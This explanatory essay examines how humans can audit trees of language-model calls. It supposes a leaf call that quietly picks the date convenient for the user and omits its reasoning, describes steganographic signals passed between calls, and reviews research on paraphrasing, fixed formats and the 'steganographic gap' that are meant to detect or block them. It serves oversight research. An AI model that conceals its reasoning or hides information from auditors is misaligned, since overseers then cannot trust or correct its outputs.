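Suppose the developer of the lease tree sized each leaf at about ten minutes of human work, but the model can do forty minutes' worth without writing it down. For convenience, the developer also gives every leaf the whole lease and the tenant's original question as background. Once someone has found clause 14, rider 3 and the letter, answering the question takes perhaps another half hour, so the model may be able to do it inside one leaf.

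Call 3a has to return the date the tenant gave notice. The letter is dated 2/12, which could mean 2 December or 12 February. Before writing anything, the model works out that the lease requires ninety days' notice, and that 2 December gives 119 days while 12 February gives only 47. It returns 2 December, the date that lets the tenant leave. Its chain of thought mentions the other dates in the lease and the landlord's reply, but doesn't mention notice periods.

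The date happens to be right in this lease. But if the lease mixed day-first and month-first dates and the landlord had never replied, the model could still choose the convenient reading of the date and quote only the dates that supported it.

An auditor would find nothing wrong in the rest of the tree. Call 3 counts from 2 December, and the root relies on call 3. If the auditor changes the date to 12 February, the root's answer changes to no, as it should. But one call reached the answer yes first and chose its subanswer to fit, even though the messages appear to lead to yes step by step. This is the common-cause pattern again, in a whole tree instead of a single chain of thought.

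Being able to do forty minutes of work unseen isn't enough for this. The leaf also needs:

- enough context to guess the root question and work out which subanswer leads to which result;
- a reason to prefer one result.

The reason need not be a plan. Training that rewarded welcome answers could make the model lean towards yes, and so could a sentence in the lease itself. A developer can't easily rule out every such influence, but does control what each call receives. Here are three possible contexts for call 3a:

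| What call 3a receives | What it could work out unseen |
|---|---|
| The whole lease and the tenant's question | The notice required, the result of each reading of the date, and which reading lets the tenant leave |
| Page 396 and the question "On what date did the tenant give notice?" | That the answer probably decides whether the notice was long enough, and that an earlier date helps the tenant |
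| The date from the letter, a list of other dates in the lease, and the question "Is 2/12 in December or February?" | Which reading fits the other dates |

With the narrowest context, the model's forty-minute horizon doesn't help because there is nothing relevant to reason about. The middle row is less reassuring because the letter names the leaving date. The model can quickly guess what the question is for, and even a model with a very short horizon could favour the earlier date.

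Some other call has to pick out the date and the list, and that call could do the unwritten reasoning, choosing a list that fits a result it has already reached. Narrow contexts move the problem to calls higher in the tree, where there are fewer to examine, but the root still has it. In a recursive language model, the root can print roughly ten pages from one block of code, which is more than enough for clause 14, rider 3 and the letter.

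### What smaller calls cost

Smaller subquestions don't reduce the room for work the model doesn't write down unless the context shrinks too. If the model is given the whole lease, a two-minute subquestion leaves as much room for that work as a ten-minute one. But in the narrowest version of call 3a, the model no longer sees the landlord's mention of December, which is the best evidence for the date.

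Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that using separate contexts reduced accuracy. Splitting the work into smaller calls also requires more calls. Cutting each leaf call from ten minutes of work to two makes about five times as many leaf calls, and adds parent calls as well.

Leaf tasks that would take a person ten minutes may now be the hardest to audit. The newest models can often complete them without writing out their reasoning, so the chain of thought need not show how the model reached the answer, and a reviewer with five minutes per call can't redo the work. A smaller task, such as checking whether a page contains a certain figure, avoids this problem because the reviewer can look at the page. On a task well beyond what it can do without writing, a model has to write down some of its reasoning, though it may still leave parts out.

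Another option is to use a weaker model for the leaves. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI researchers, found that a smaller model reasoning at greater length can match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it uses more computation. The study did not test decomposition trees, but the same trade-off should be possible in them. A model that can do only six minutes of work without writing it down would have to write down part of a ten-minute task.

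The study also found that a monitor did better when it could read a model's reasoning in reply to follow-up questions. In a tree, an auditor could ask a suspicious leaf such questions without narrowing the leaf's context. This would help most when the first chain of thought merely left something out. It would help less if the leaf had chosen its subanswer to fit the root question, because it could choose its explanation in the same way.

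## Information hidden in messages between calls

A leaf that settles the root question without writing anything down can influence the rest of the tree only through its subanswer. The examples so far have assumed that messages contain no hidden information. If one call could hide information in its message and another could read it, several calls could share unwritten work, and the tree could do more unseen work than a single call's time horizon allows.

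Steganography is the practice of hiding information in something that looks ordinary. In a tree of calls, a message is steganographic if it looks innocent to the auditor but gives another call usable information that the auditor can't get from it. Suppose call 3 sends call 3a the question "On what date did the tenant give notice?", and its phrasing also conveys that the tenant hopes for an early date. The developer narrowed call 3a's context to keep that information out. The log would contain the question word for word, but the auditor would not know what else it had conveyed to call 3a.

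### Concealment and shorthand

*Steganography in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (Ray, 2022) describes how training could produce hidden information by accident, without any intention to deceive. A model can word the same statement in many ways, and at first it chooses among them at random. Some wordings happen to coincide with correct answers. If the developer trains the model on its successful attempts, the model learns to repeat those wordings and respond to them, even though the choice of wording means nothing to a human reader.

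Training may also favor a private shorthand, for instance if developers penalize long messages. Call 1b might return "R3 adj." and call 2 might always interpret this as "rider 3 adds thirty days." An auditor can at least see that this is shorthand and look for its meaning, but a shorthand made of ordinary English words would be much harder to notice.

It can be difficult to tell shorthand from deliberate concealment. OpenAI's o3 sometimes uses strange words in its chain of thought, and Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, consider it unclear whether these are encoded reasoning or harmless. The difference matters because a requirement to write plainly may be enough to stop shorthand, but a model trying to conceal something has a reason to look for another way to do it. In both cases, the transcript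 omits something that a call used.

### The informed oversight problem

In 2016 Christiano described the informed oversight problem, in which an overseer who rewards an output may not know everything its producer knows about it. His first example was an AI that makes art. The overseer wants original work but sees only the finished painting, and can't tell whether the AI copied it from a picture the overseer has never seen. A later example was an AI that defends a computer network. The overseer can observe every bit that crosses the network without understanding what the traffic does. If the overseer rewards the AI whenever no attack seems to have happened, the AI also earns rewards for hiding attacks.

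jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, states the problem more formally. An agent A produces an output y, and an overseer B gives it a score B(y), which is meant to estimate the output's true value, U(y). The overseer can be smarter than the agent and still score badly, because the agent may have thoughts while choosing y that the overseer doesn't have. In one example, the agent submits part of a Sudoku solution, and the overseer can't tell whether it belongs to any complete solution. In another, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. An overseer who can't detect the messages has to give every picture the same score, so the agent has no reason to leave them out.

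A comment on Arbital's copy of the same article, *Informed oversight*, points out that the agent can justify its Sudoku fragment by showing the full solution, but has no short proof that a picture contains no message. An auditor of a decomposition tree faces the second, harder problem, that of checking that the messages between calls contain no hidden information.

jessicat considers letting the overseer see the agent's thoughts as well as its output, but notes that the overseer would then need to understand something about how the agent works. A transcript is an attempt at this remedy, and steganography would defeat it by putting some of the thoughts in a form the overseer can't read.

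Christiano thought amplification needed a solution to this problem because of how the next model would be trained. In versions that use reinforcement learning, an overseer, who is a person working with copies of the current model, scores the next model's answers. The next model learns patterns from a vast number of examples, and the overseer may be unable to work out why an answer based on those patterns is good. Overseers who reward only what they understand will end up with a weaker model than less careful developers, but rewarding whatever seems to work may produce answers that only look good. Training the model to imitate answers removes the score it could exploit, but Christiano thought overseers would still need to know what the model had learned in case it developed aims of its own.

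Saunders's *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight* offers a partial solution. It assumes the overseer can describe a set of advice in which at least one item would always expose the concealment. This is a strong assumption for a hidden signal, because the overseer would already need a good idea of what form the signal might take.

### Why trees are both exposed and protected

Most trees use the same model for every call, so the sender and receiver of a message have the same habits and associations. They may therefore respond to the same signal without having agreed on it. A tree can also contain many messages. The tree of 88,573 calls described earlier has 88,572 links, each carrying a subquestion down and a subanswer up.

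A comment on Ray's post suggests that a parent in HCH might hide the original question inside its subquestions. This would undo the benefit of separate contexts, even though the subquestions would still look neutral in the log.

According to the same comment, hidden messages would probably not be worthwhile in most cases, because a call that has a useful fact can write it down. This seems right for most of the lease tree, where, for example, hiding rider 3 would not help call 1b. The argument is weaker when the design keeps useful information from a call, and the comment makes an exception for cases where a model has information and then loses access to it. Narrow contexts create this situation on purpose. If training rewards only the root's final answer, it may also reward any phrasing that gets the missing information through.

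Narrow contexts limit what a call can hide in its messages, because it can't pass on information it doesn't have. Short messages leave little room for a second meaning. Every message also passes through ordinary software, which can rewrite it, check its format or block it before the next call receives it. A single chain of thought has no points where software can do this unless a developer adds them.

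### How much a message can hide

If a sender can express the same content in k equally plausible ways, its choice among them can carry at most

log₂(k) bits

of hidden information. One bit answers one yes-or-no question. The limit holds because a reader who knows which of k phrasings the sender chose can distinguish at most k possibilities. Here are invented figures for call 3a, which has to report that the tenant gave notice on 2 December 2026:

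| Form of the subanswer | Plausible phrasings | Most hidden bits |
|---|---|---|
| A free sentence | 16 | 4 |
| A short phrase | 4 | 2 |
| A date in a fixed format | 1 | 0 |

Phrasings are rarely equally likely. If a sender has to use each one as often as it normally would, to avoid detection by someone who counts them, the limit is the entropy of the choice:

−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the usual probability of the i-th phrasing. If four phrasings have probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the limit is about 1.4 bits instead of 2.

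With 2 hidden bits in each subanswer, the large tree could hold 177,144 hidden bits, or about 22 kilobytes. But the 2-bit limit applies to each link separately, so the root, which receives three subanswers, can get at most 6 hidden bits from them, however many calls lie below.

This protection depends on short messages. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) measured the entropy of answers that Llama 2, an open-weight model, gave to general instructions. The answers averaged 1,274 characters and 783 bits of entropy. At that rate, a 60-character subanswer would have about 37 bits. Some of that entropy comes from choices about what to say, so the wording alone could hide less information.

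One bit may be enough to do harm. In the lease example, it could signal to call 3a whether an earlier date would be welcome.

### Rewriting messages

The best-studied defence is paraphrasing, in which a second model rewords each message and the next call receives only the new version. Roger and Greenblatt recommend using a weaker model for this, since a model that can't read the hidden signal can't deliberately preserve it.

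They first showed that a model could learn to use hidden reasoning. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model, to write one intermediate result in disguised form, which helped it infer a user's politics and give answers to match. Its answers agreed with the user 80 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for a model trained to answer directly. In two of six training runs, the model failed to learn the technique properly.

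To test paraphrasing as a defence, Roger and Greenblatt wrote programs that hid random bit strings in models' answers. They used programs to test the defence against stronger methods than a model of that time was likely to learn. GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrased the answers, and a decoder tried to recover the strings. If a decoder recovers a whole n-bit string in a fraction f of attempts, the channel carries roughly f × n bits per answer. For example, a 30-bit string recovered in one of every twenty attempts counts as about 1.5 bits.

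Paraphrasing nearly always reduced the hidden information to less than 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. It hardly affected the quality of answers to mathematics problems, but lowered scores on general instructions by 8 per cent. Roger and Greenblatt concluded that encoded reasoning would be mostly useless with so little capacity. Their conclusion is reasonable for long reasoning, but less reassuring for a tree of calls, where one hidden bit could settle an ambiguous date.

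A paraphraser also can't remove information carried by a message's meaning. Suppose call 1a finds three relevant clauses and reports two. Its choice of clauses may convey information to its parent, and an accurate paraphrase will keep the same two clauses. Roger and Greenblatt discuss similar cases, in which a weak paraphraser may be unable to replace an unusual example with a better-known one or to determine whether it can safely swap two steps in a program. They suggest penalizing answers that make unusual choices where a standard one exists.

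Anwar and colleagues later tested this limit. They trained a model to write summaries of loan applications that secretly indicated whether the applicant was English or Welsh, and to decide the loans from the summaries. In this artificial task, nationality settled every decision, while a reader who didn't know it could get only about 70 per cent right. The researchers hid the signal in six ways, two for each row of the table:

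| Where the signal was | Correct decisions before rewriting | After light rewriting | After aggressive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 100%, 100% | 100%, 96% | 61%, 74% |
| Wording | 100%, 100% | 84%, 50% | 38%, 52% |
| Meaning | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 95%, 100% |

Light rewriting removed only one of the six signals. Aggressive rewriting disrupted all the signals in formatting and wording, but it also damaged the content of about 16 per cent of the summaries. For instance, it turned annual expenses into monthly ones and twelve years into "a decade and a half". In the lease tree, a paraphraser that changed "Sixty days" to "two months" would alter the notice period, because two consecutive months can have 59 to 62 days.

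The researchers planted these signals deliberately. Signals that emerge during ordinary training might be less distinct and easier to disrupt.

The timing of the paraphraser's introduction also matters. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) cites experiments by Mathew and colleagues in which two models trained against a paraphraser still passed hidden information. The paper suggests training with one paraphraser and deploying with a very different one, since a signal adapted to the first might not survive the second.

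Paraphrasing can also test for hidden information. Roger (2025), in *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?*, took 10,000 correct chains of thought on mathematics from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had another model paraphrase them. Roger then trained the base model on the paraphrases and compared its scores with those of the same model trained on the originals. Similar scores would suggest that the original wording held nothing the model needed.

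Anwar and colleagues argue that comparing scores before and after paraphrasing would be inconclusive, because similar scores could mean that the hidden signal survived the paraphrasing, and a lower score could mean that the paraphraser damaged the ordinary reasoning. They also report that, as of April 2026, Anthropic was the only leading AI company to have published tests for encoded reasoning.

### Fixed formats and mixed models

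For short factual answers, a developer can remove the choice of wording instead of scrambling it. The software can require call 3a to return a date in one format, call 2a to return a number of days, and calls 1a and 1b to list clauses in page order. It can reject anything else.

A fixed format works less well when an answer needs explanation. Call 1b's answer includes the fact that rider 3 changes the notice period in clause 14, which a list of clause numbers would omit. The answer itself can also still carry a signal, since call 3a can return the convenient date if the date is ambiguous.

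Another option is to use different models for neighboring calls. A comment on Ray's post suggests this, reasoning that separately trained models are less likely to share a private code. Anwar and colleagues found some support for the idea when they trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write in a disguised form and asked other models to recover information from the text. Models based on GPT-4.1 did better than those based on GPT-5, possibly because they were more similar to the model that wrote the text, though GPT-5's stricter safeguards may also explain the difference. Using two models from the same family may therefore offer little protection.

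Some signals are readable to almost any model. In another loan experiment, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to write summaries whose style revealed the expected decision. The original model, without this training, predicted the decision from these summaries as accurately as the trained one, at about 88 per cent. Mixing models wouldn't block this kind of signal, but an auditor could use a separate model to read it.

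### Comparing two readers

The traditional way to look for steganography is to compare a message with ordinary text, but nobody has a sample of model reasoning known to be free of hidden information. Even with such a sample, the comparison would miss some hidden information, because some methods of hiding it produce text statistically identical to ordinary text.

Anwar and colleagues instead compare how useful a message is to two readers. The receiver may know how to decode it. The sentinel is a trusted reader of similar ability who doesn't. Both attempt the same task, with and without the message. Write U for a reader's best average score on the task. The usable information in the message is

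I = U(with the message) − U(without the message)

and the steganographic gap is

Δ = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

A positive gap Δ means the message helps the receiver more than it helps the sentinel. Dividing Δ by I(receiver) gives the share of the receiver's benefit that the sentinel can't get.

Suppose an auditor suspects that call 3's subquestions reveal which answer the user hopes for. The auditor writes several hundred test leases, half for users who hope the answer is yes and half for users who hope it is no. The tree's own model and the sentinel each guess which kind of user is involved. Without the subquestion, both are right 50 per cent of the time. With it, the model is right 90 per cent of the time and the sentinel 55 per cent. The subquestion improves the model's accuracy by 40 percentage points but the sentinel's by only 5, so the sentinel misses 35/40, or about 88 per cent, of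 the usable information.

To test the measure, Anwar and colleagues created hidden information by training models to reason in private code words on a puzzle about tracking coin flips. The share that the sentinel missed was 0.92 when it knew none of the words, 0.29 when it knew half, and about zero when it was identical to the receiver. The gap also shrank when the sentinel had longer to think, because it worked out the code more often.

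They also trained a paraphraser to minimize the gap without changing the receiver's answers. It nearly closed the gap by making the hidden information usable to the sentinel. This would be better for an auditor than deleting the information, because the rewritten transcript would show more of what the calls had used. In the six tests with loan summaries, the measured gap ranged from 27 to 52 points, including for the two signals carried in meaning that both paraphrasers left almost untouched.

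The auditor has to choose a task that depends on the hidden information and has known answers. In one experiment, the gap for the same disguised text was almost zero when the task was to solve the problem, but large when the task was to detect whether the text mentioned being evaluated. A receiver could also hide the gap by deliberately doing badly on the task.

A gap can also appear because the sentinel is worse at the task. One of the loan results was inflated because the sentinel performed poorly on summaries written in an unfamiliar style. When it rewrote the summaries in its own style before doing the task, its accuracy rose from about 48 to 65 per cent.

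If every call in a tree uses the same model, another copy of that model would be a poor sentinel. It could decode whatever the calls can decode, so the gap would be close to zero even if no person could understand the messages. Anwar and colleagues suggest using human readers as the reference when the goal is reasoning that people can follow. For a large tree, a different model that approximates human readers would be cheaper.

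### What current models can do

In early 2026, Anwar and colleagues described models' steganographic abilities as "nascent". Models could reason in simple codes when instructed to, but they did worse as the text became longer or more complex. A September 2026 paper, *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, states its conclusion in its title.

That difference is less reassuring for a tree than for a single chain of thought. A call that can do forty minutes of work without writing anything down only needs to pass on a result, which could be as little as one bit, and doesn't need to encode its reasoning.

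An auditor can check for some hidden information with the intervention test described earlier. Rewording call 3's subanswer without changing the facts made almost no difference to root A. If root A's yes answers had fallen from 98 to 70 out of 100, the wording would have affected the answer in a way the facts didn't explain. The test would miss a signal carried by the choice of facts, because the auditor's rewording would preserve it.

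## Judging one step without seeing the rest of the tree

Even if a transcript is complete and faithful, and its messages contain no hidden information, a reviewer still has to decide whether the steps are sound. Nobody can read everything around each step in a tree of 88,573 calls, so the reviewer may see only a call's question, the subanswers it received, and its answer. The most direct evidence on whether people can judge a step from so little comes from Ought, which used people in its experiments because language models at the time were too weak for open-ended reasoning.

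### Ought's experiment with film reviews

Ought first had people answer questions by splitting them into smaller ones, but any interesting task needed an enormous tree. In March 2019 it switched to having people check answers, as its *What we do and why* (2019) explains. A judge who could read at most 650 characters chose between two experts' answers to a question about a music review. Both experts had read the whole review, but one was trying to mislead the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions, and a new judge settled each one in the same way. These trees also grew large, and one was still unfinished after 22 people had worked on 195 assignments over more than two months. Ought had not yet shown that the method worked reliably.

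In January 2020, Ought published a simpler experiment. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert then built an argument for the claim, even if it was false, from subclaims and short quotations. A second expert added quotations meant to undermine each step. Every argument came in three versions:

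- Depth 0: the claim alone.
- Depth 1: the claim, with quotations for and against it.
- Depth 2: the claim and its subclaims, with quotations for and against.

Each participant judged a single step without seeing the review or the other steps. For the top step of a depth-2 argument, participants assumed the subclaims were true and estimated how likely that made the main claim. For a lower step, they estimated how likely a subclaim was, given the quotations. Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 51 arguments. For 49 of the arguments, at least four people judged every step.

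Ought combined the judgments on a step by taking a percentile. For example, the 25th percentile of 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent is 17.5 per cent. A step passed if this figure was above a threshold, and a claim counted as true only if every step in its argument passed. For each depth, Ought chose the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while keeping more than 80 per cent of accepted claims true:

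| Result | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Claims classified correctly | 55% | 65% | 69% |

Depth 0 was a control to check that people couldn't guess the answers without evidence, and they couldn't. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of the 51 right. With evidence they did better than chance, though they still rejected more than half of the true claims. The difference between depths 1 and 2 was too small to show whether judgments improve as arguments get deeper.

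People noticed some bad steps. In nine of the 25 depth-2 arguments for false claims, the 25th-percentile estimate for the weakest step was below 25 per cent. Only one of the 24 arguments for true claims had a step that weak. But people disagreed widely about the same step, and they tended to believe what they read. The average estimate for most steps was above 50 per cent, even in arguments for false claims.

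This disagreement made the results sensitive to the choice of settings. With the median judgment and a threshold of 75 per cent, accuracy at depth 2 fell to 55 per cent, barely better than rejecting every claim. Ought chose the settings used for the table after seeing the data, so 69 per cent is probably too high.

### What the judges missed

To study the errors, Ought used the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 per cent, which accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones. In eight of the nine false positives, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a critic was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the critic discussed the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. None shows that the critic was glad about the political statement in particular, though they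 seem to support the claim. The critic wanted people to see the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, and no quotation from the review could show that evidence was missing.

Other steps looked sound only because the judge couldn't see the rest of the review. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called them "kids" and "brats". The critic meant immature adults, one of whom had finished college. If S is the false claim, q the quotation and t the whole review, Ought describes the typical pattern as

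P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

An opposing quotation was limited to about 200 characters, but the text that would correct the impression was often spread over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters.

Short extracts also made some true claims hard to support. In six of the twelve false negatives, the evidence was ambiguous or indirect. In one review, for example, a paragraph describes at length the indignities a film's heroine suffers. The paragraph as a whole conveys that the critic liked the film, but no single sentence does. Mistakes by the experts who built the arguments contributed to eight of the twelve false negatives.

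Ought listed several other weaknesses. Its own employees, who knew the purpose of the experiment, wrote both the claims and the arguments. Some participants judged more than one step of the same argument, though Ought excluded judgments from people who said this had affected them. Judges of the top step at depth 2 could read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 at depth 1. Ought later described its findings from this period as brittle and dependent on the task. When an experiment failed, the researchers often couldn't tell whether the task or the method had caused the failure.

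Ought's error rates don't apply directly to transcripts. Half of Ought's arguments were attempts to support something false, while most trees are not, and an auditor can open source pages that Ought's judges could not. The judges' failure to notice missing evidence seems more likely to carry over, because an auditor has no reason to open a page without knowing that it matters.

### Ten minutes at a time

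In an earlier experiment, from September to November 2018, Ought let people read everything their predecessors had written but gave them little time to do it. 103 volunteer programmers worked on 40 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. Each person had ten minutes with a shared document of notes and the code so far, then handed both to someone new. One person working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem. The volunteers spent a total of 48 hours and solved four of the 40 problems.

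One participant sometimes found ten pages of notes with no clear next step, and in a few cases spent the full ten minutes reading. They made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. On one problem, an error in a single line of code was still there at the end of a chain of 41 people. The problem was complicated enough that participants had little chance of finding the error in ten minutes.

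The low success rate is weak evidence that the work couldn't be split. The volunteers had 48 hours for 40 problems, an average of 72 minutes each, and some of the problems would have taken one person that long. Most volunteers also had little chance to practise. The handovers are more informative for auditing. A reviewer with five minutes per call may know little more than someone who can see only one step, even with permission to open the whole tree.

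### Whether small human trials count

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the relay's result was predictable. He argues that businesses have always had strong reasons to divide intellectual work, but still do it badly outside a few settings such as production lines. In one of his examples, a business owner drafts a contract with a lawyer. The owner knows its purpose and the lawyer knows the law, but Wentworth expects that an owner who also knew the law would usually write a better contract. A safety method built on decomposition needs nearly every part of a hard problem to split well, because one part that doesn't can ruin the answer. He offers this argument as a strong intuition and says his considered view is milder.

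Wentworth also doubts that good intentions would protect a large tree. Each parent chooses which subanswers to pass on, and parents will tend to pass on persuasive ones whether or not they are true. With enough calls, the answers that reach the root may have been selected mainly because they were convincing.

Defenders of decomposition reply that small human trials don't test large automated trees. If every call is a copy of the same model, developers can design an elaborate way of working once and use it everywhere, whereas each new person in a relay has to learn it. Copies of a model also have less reason to play office politics. Size might matter too, because a hundred rounds of amplification with two subquestions per call would approximate a group of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, which could use methods that no human organisation could. Before the relay began, one defender predicted that ten minutes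 would be far too short for the harder problems.

Wentworth accepts the point about shared methods but thinks people should test such methods on humans now. He rejects the argument from size because human bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow, and nobody has given a good reason to expect the trend to reverse.

The defenders are right that we can't learn much from a few days of volunteers' time about what a large tree of models could solve. But their reply is less helpful for auditing, because however well the calls work together, a human reviewer still has only a few minutes and sees only a small part of the tree, much like Ought's judges. Using models as reviewers would change this, but those models would need checking too.

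### Finding a faulty step when the answer is known

In *Iterated Decomposition*, a later project from Ought, the developers already had the correct answers when they looked for faulty steps, and their viewer let them compare all calls of the same type. The repairs improved all three systems they worked on. Accuracy rose from 25 to 65 per cent at describing the placebo in a medical trial, from 53 to 70 per cent at reporting how well patients kept to their treatment, and from 38 to 69 per cent on questions about language-processing papers.

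The errors they found show that a step can look correct on its own even when the final answer is wrong. In the first version of the system for reporting treatment, one step picked the most relevant paragraph of a paper and another answered from it. Four-fifths of the system's errors were false reports that the paper didn't mention the information. In all 51 of these cases, the chosen paragraph didn't mention it, so a reviewer who saw only the answering step would have been right to approve it. The mistake was in the choice of paragraph, and a reviewer could recognise it only by knowing what the other paragraphs contained.

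Some paragraphs were also hard to understand alone. For example, one might list the groups in a trial without naming the trial. The developers tried adding context from earlier paragraphs in square brackets. With this context, the same system's accuracy at identifying the experiments in a paper rose from 55 to 65 per cent, but it fell from 78 to 75 per cent for the groups and from 61 to 54 per cent for how well patients kept to their treatment. The developers thought the extra text added noise to the passages about keeping to treatment, since most of them were already clear. A reviewer needs the context that bears on a step, and adding other text may not help.

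### A subquestion nobody asked

Suppose that under clause 31, on page 140 of the lease, notices of every kind, from repairs to rent reviews, take effect on the first day of the month after they arrive. Call 1a had to find clauses that deal with leaving early. Clause 31 doesn't mention leaving, so a reviewer could reasonably accept an answer that omits it. Call 3a reports the right date for the letter, and call 3 correctly counts 119 days.

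But a letter that arrives in December takes effect on 1 January, only 89 days before 31 March. The tenant is one day short, so the root's answer should be no.

The mistake is in the root's list of subquestions, which doesn't include when a notice takes effect. A reviewer who opens the root sees three sensible subquestions, each with a clear answer. Even reading all ten calls wouldn't reveal the omission, because none of them mentions clause 31. To notice it, the reviewer would need something from outside the transcript, such as the lease's table of contents or a solicitor's checklist for ending a tenancy.

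Psychologists have studied a similar problem with fault trees, diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Fault trees* found that people were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". People also judged a branch to be more important when it was split into two. Splitting call 3 into 3a and 3b might likewise make the tenant's notice look thoroughly checked.

An extra subquestion, such as "What else could change the answer?", might reveal clause 31. Research on fault trees gives some reason for caution about such catch-alls. When a fault tree omits some causes, people should add the probability of those causes to the branch for all other causes, but Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, report that people add only part of it. A reviewer could instead write their own list of subquestions before looking at the root's, then compare the two.

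### A word that changes meaning between calls

Suppose there is no clause 31, but page 3 of the lease defines "days" as working days. Call 2a reads clause 14 and returns "Sixty days", which matches the text. Call 2b returns thirty more, and call 2 adds them to get ninety. Call 3 counts the days between 2 December and 31 March on an ordinary calendar and returns 119. The root compares the two numbers and answers yes.

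The 119 days are exactly seventeen weeks, which contain 85 working days before subtracting public holidays, so the notice was too short. A reviewer of call 2a would see a figure that matches page 61, and a reviewer of call 3 would see a correct subtraction. To find the error, a reviewer would have to read both calls together with the definition on page 3. If the developer required a unit for every number, call 2a would have to specify the kind of day, but it could do so reliably only if it also received page 3.

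Meanings can also shift when a call rewords what it received. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had models repeatedly translate documents from English into French or Thai and back. Small changes in phrasing, meaning and factual detail accumulated. Most trees involve no translation and far fewer rewrites, so their messages should drift less. But a parent usually receives only the latest wording, which doesn't show that "working" has been dropped from "working days". Paraphrasing every message to remove hidden signals would create more chances for such changes.

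### Small slants that add up

An error can also be too small in each call for a reviewer to object to. Suppose the tenant's letter had been less definite, and the text changed as follows on its way to the root:

| Source | Text |
|---|---|
| Letter | If my new job is confirmed, I expect to move out around the end of March. |
| Call 3b | The tenant expects to leave at the end of March, depending on a job. |
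| Call 3 | The tenant wrote on 2 December that they expect to leave at the end of March. |
| Root | The tenant gave notice on 2 December to leave on 31 March. |

Each line is close to the one above it, so a hurried reviewer might accept any of the three changes, but together they turn a conditional plan into formal notice. People may agree that the conclusion is wrong but disagree about which step went wrong. The original letter is the most useful context here, because a reviewer can compare it directly with the root's statement without reading the calls between them.

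Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tested whether small biases grow in this way. They passed 20 texts through chains of 50 model calls, each of which rephrased the text, continued it, or wrote a new one inspired by it. After every call, they measured how positive, toxic, difficult and long the text was. The results at the end of a chain often differed significantly from those after the first call, so testing one call wouldn't have predicted them. Looser instructions produced a stronger pull towards particular kinds of text, which is another reason to give calls narrow tasks and fixed formats. The models are now old, and 50 rewrites is far more than a message goes through in a tree ten levels deep.

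Ought's rule for combining judgments accepts an argument whenever every step passes, so it also does not account for how the chance of error grows with the number of steps. Suppose the threshold is 75 per cent and judges consider each of an argument's four steps 80 per cent likely to hold. All four steps pass, but if they fail independently, the chance that they all hold is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

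Slants can add up across a tree as well as along one branch. In a larger lease tree, ten calls might each interpret an ambiguous passage in the tenant's favor. Each interpretation would be defensible, so a reviewer who opened only one of these calls would have no reason to reject it. But if each passage had two equally likely readings, all ten would favor the tenant only about once in a thousand trees. To notice the pattern, a reviewer has to see the passages and their interpretations together and know which answer the tenant wanted.

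## How many calls can be checked, and what sampling finds

A large tree may contain a million calls, far more than a reviewer can open.

### The size of a tree

If every call above the bottom level sends b subquestions, and the tree goes down d levels below the root, it contains

1 + b + b² + … + b^d = (b^(d+1) − 1) / (b − 1)

calls. With b = 10 and d = 6, that is 1,111,111 calls, of which a million are leaves. At five minutes per call, one full-time reviewer would need about 46 years to check them all. In a working week of about 42 hours, the reviewer could check 500.

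Current recursive language models usually produce wide, shallow trees. Zhang and colleagues mostly allowed one level of subcalls and tested up to three. On a benchmark that requires classifying nearly every line of a long list, Qwen3-Coder averaged about 500 subcalls in the runs it got right, so checking one answer would take the whole week. One step of a published run made 382 subcalls. The model made thousands of subcalls for basic tasks before the researchers added a warning to its instructions.

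*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer run, in which a model solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs. The puzzle had 20 disks, so it took 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Each move used at least three calls of its own, and each call received only the general strategy, the current position and the previous move. Ordinary code can check every move in this puzzle, but most decomposition trees have no such checker.

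### What a random sample shows

Suppose a share p of the calls is bad, and a reviewer who recognizes every bad call picks n calls at random. The chance of finding at least one bad call is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of calls are faulty, a random sample of 299 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one faulty call. The size of the tree hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 299 reviews work about as well for a million calls as for a hundred thousand.

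If the reviewer checks 500 calls and finds nothing wrong, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.6 per cent of the calls are bad. In the tree of 1,111,111 calls, that still allows up to about 6,600 bad ones. If they find five bad calls, the best estimate is that 1 per cent of all calls are bad, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.3 to 2.3 per cent.

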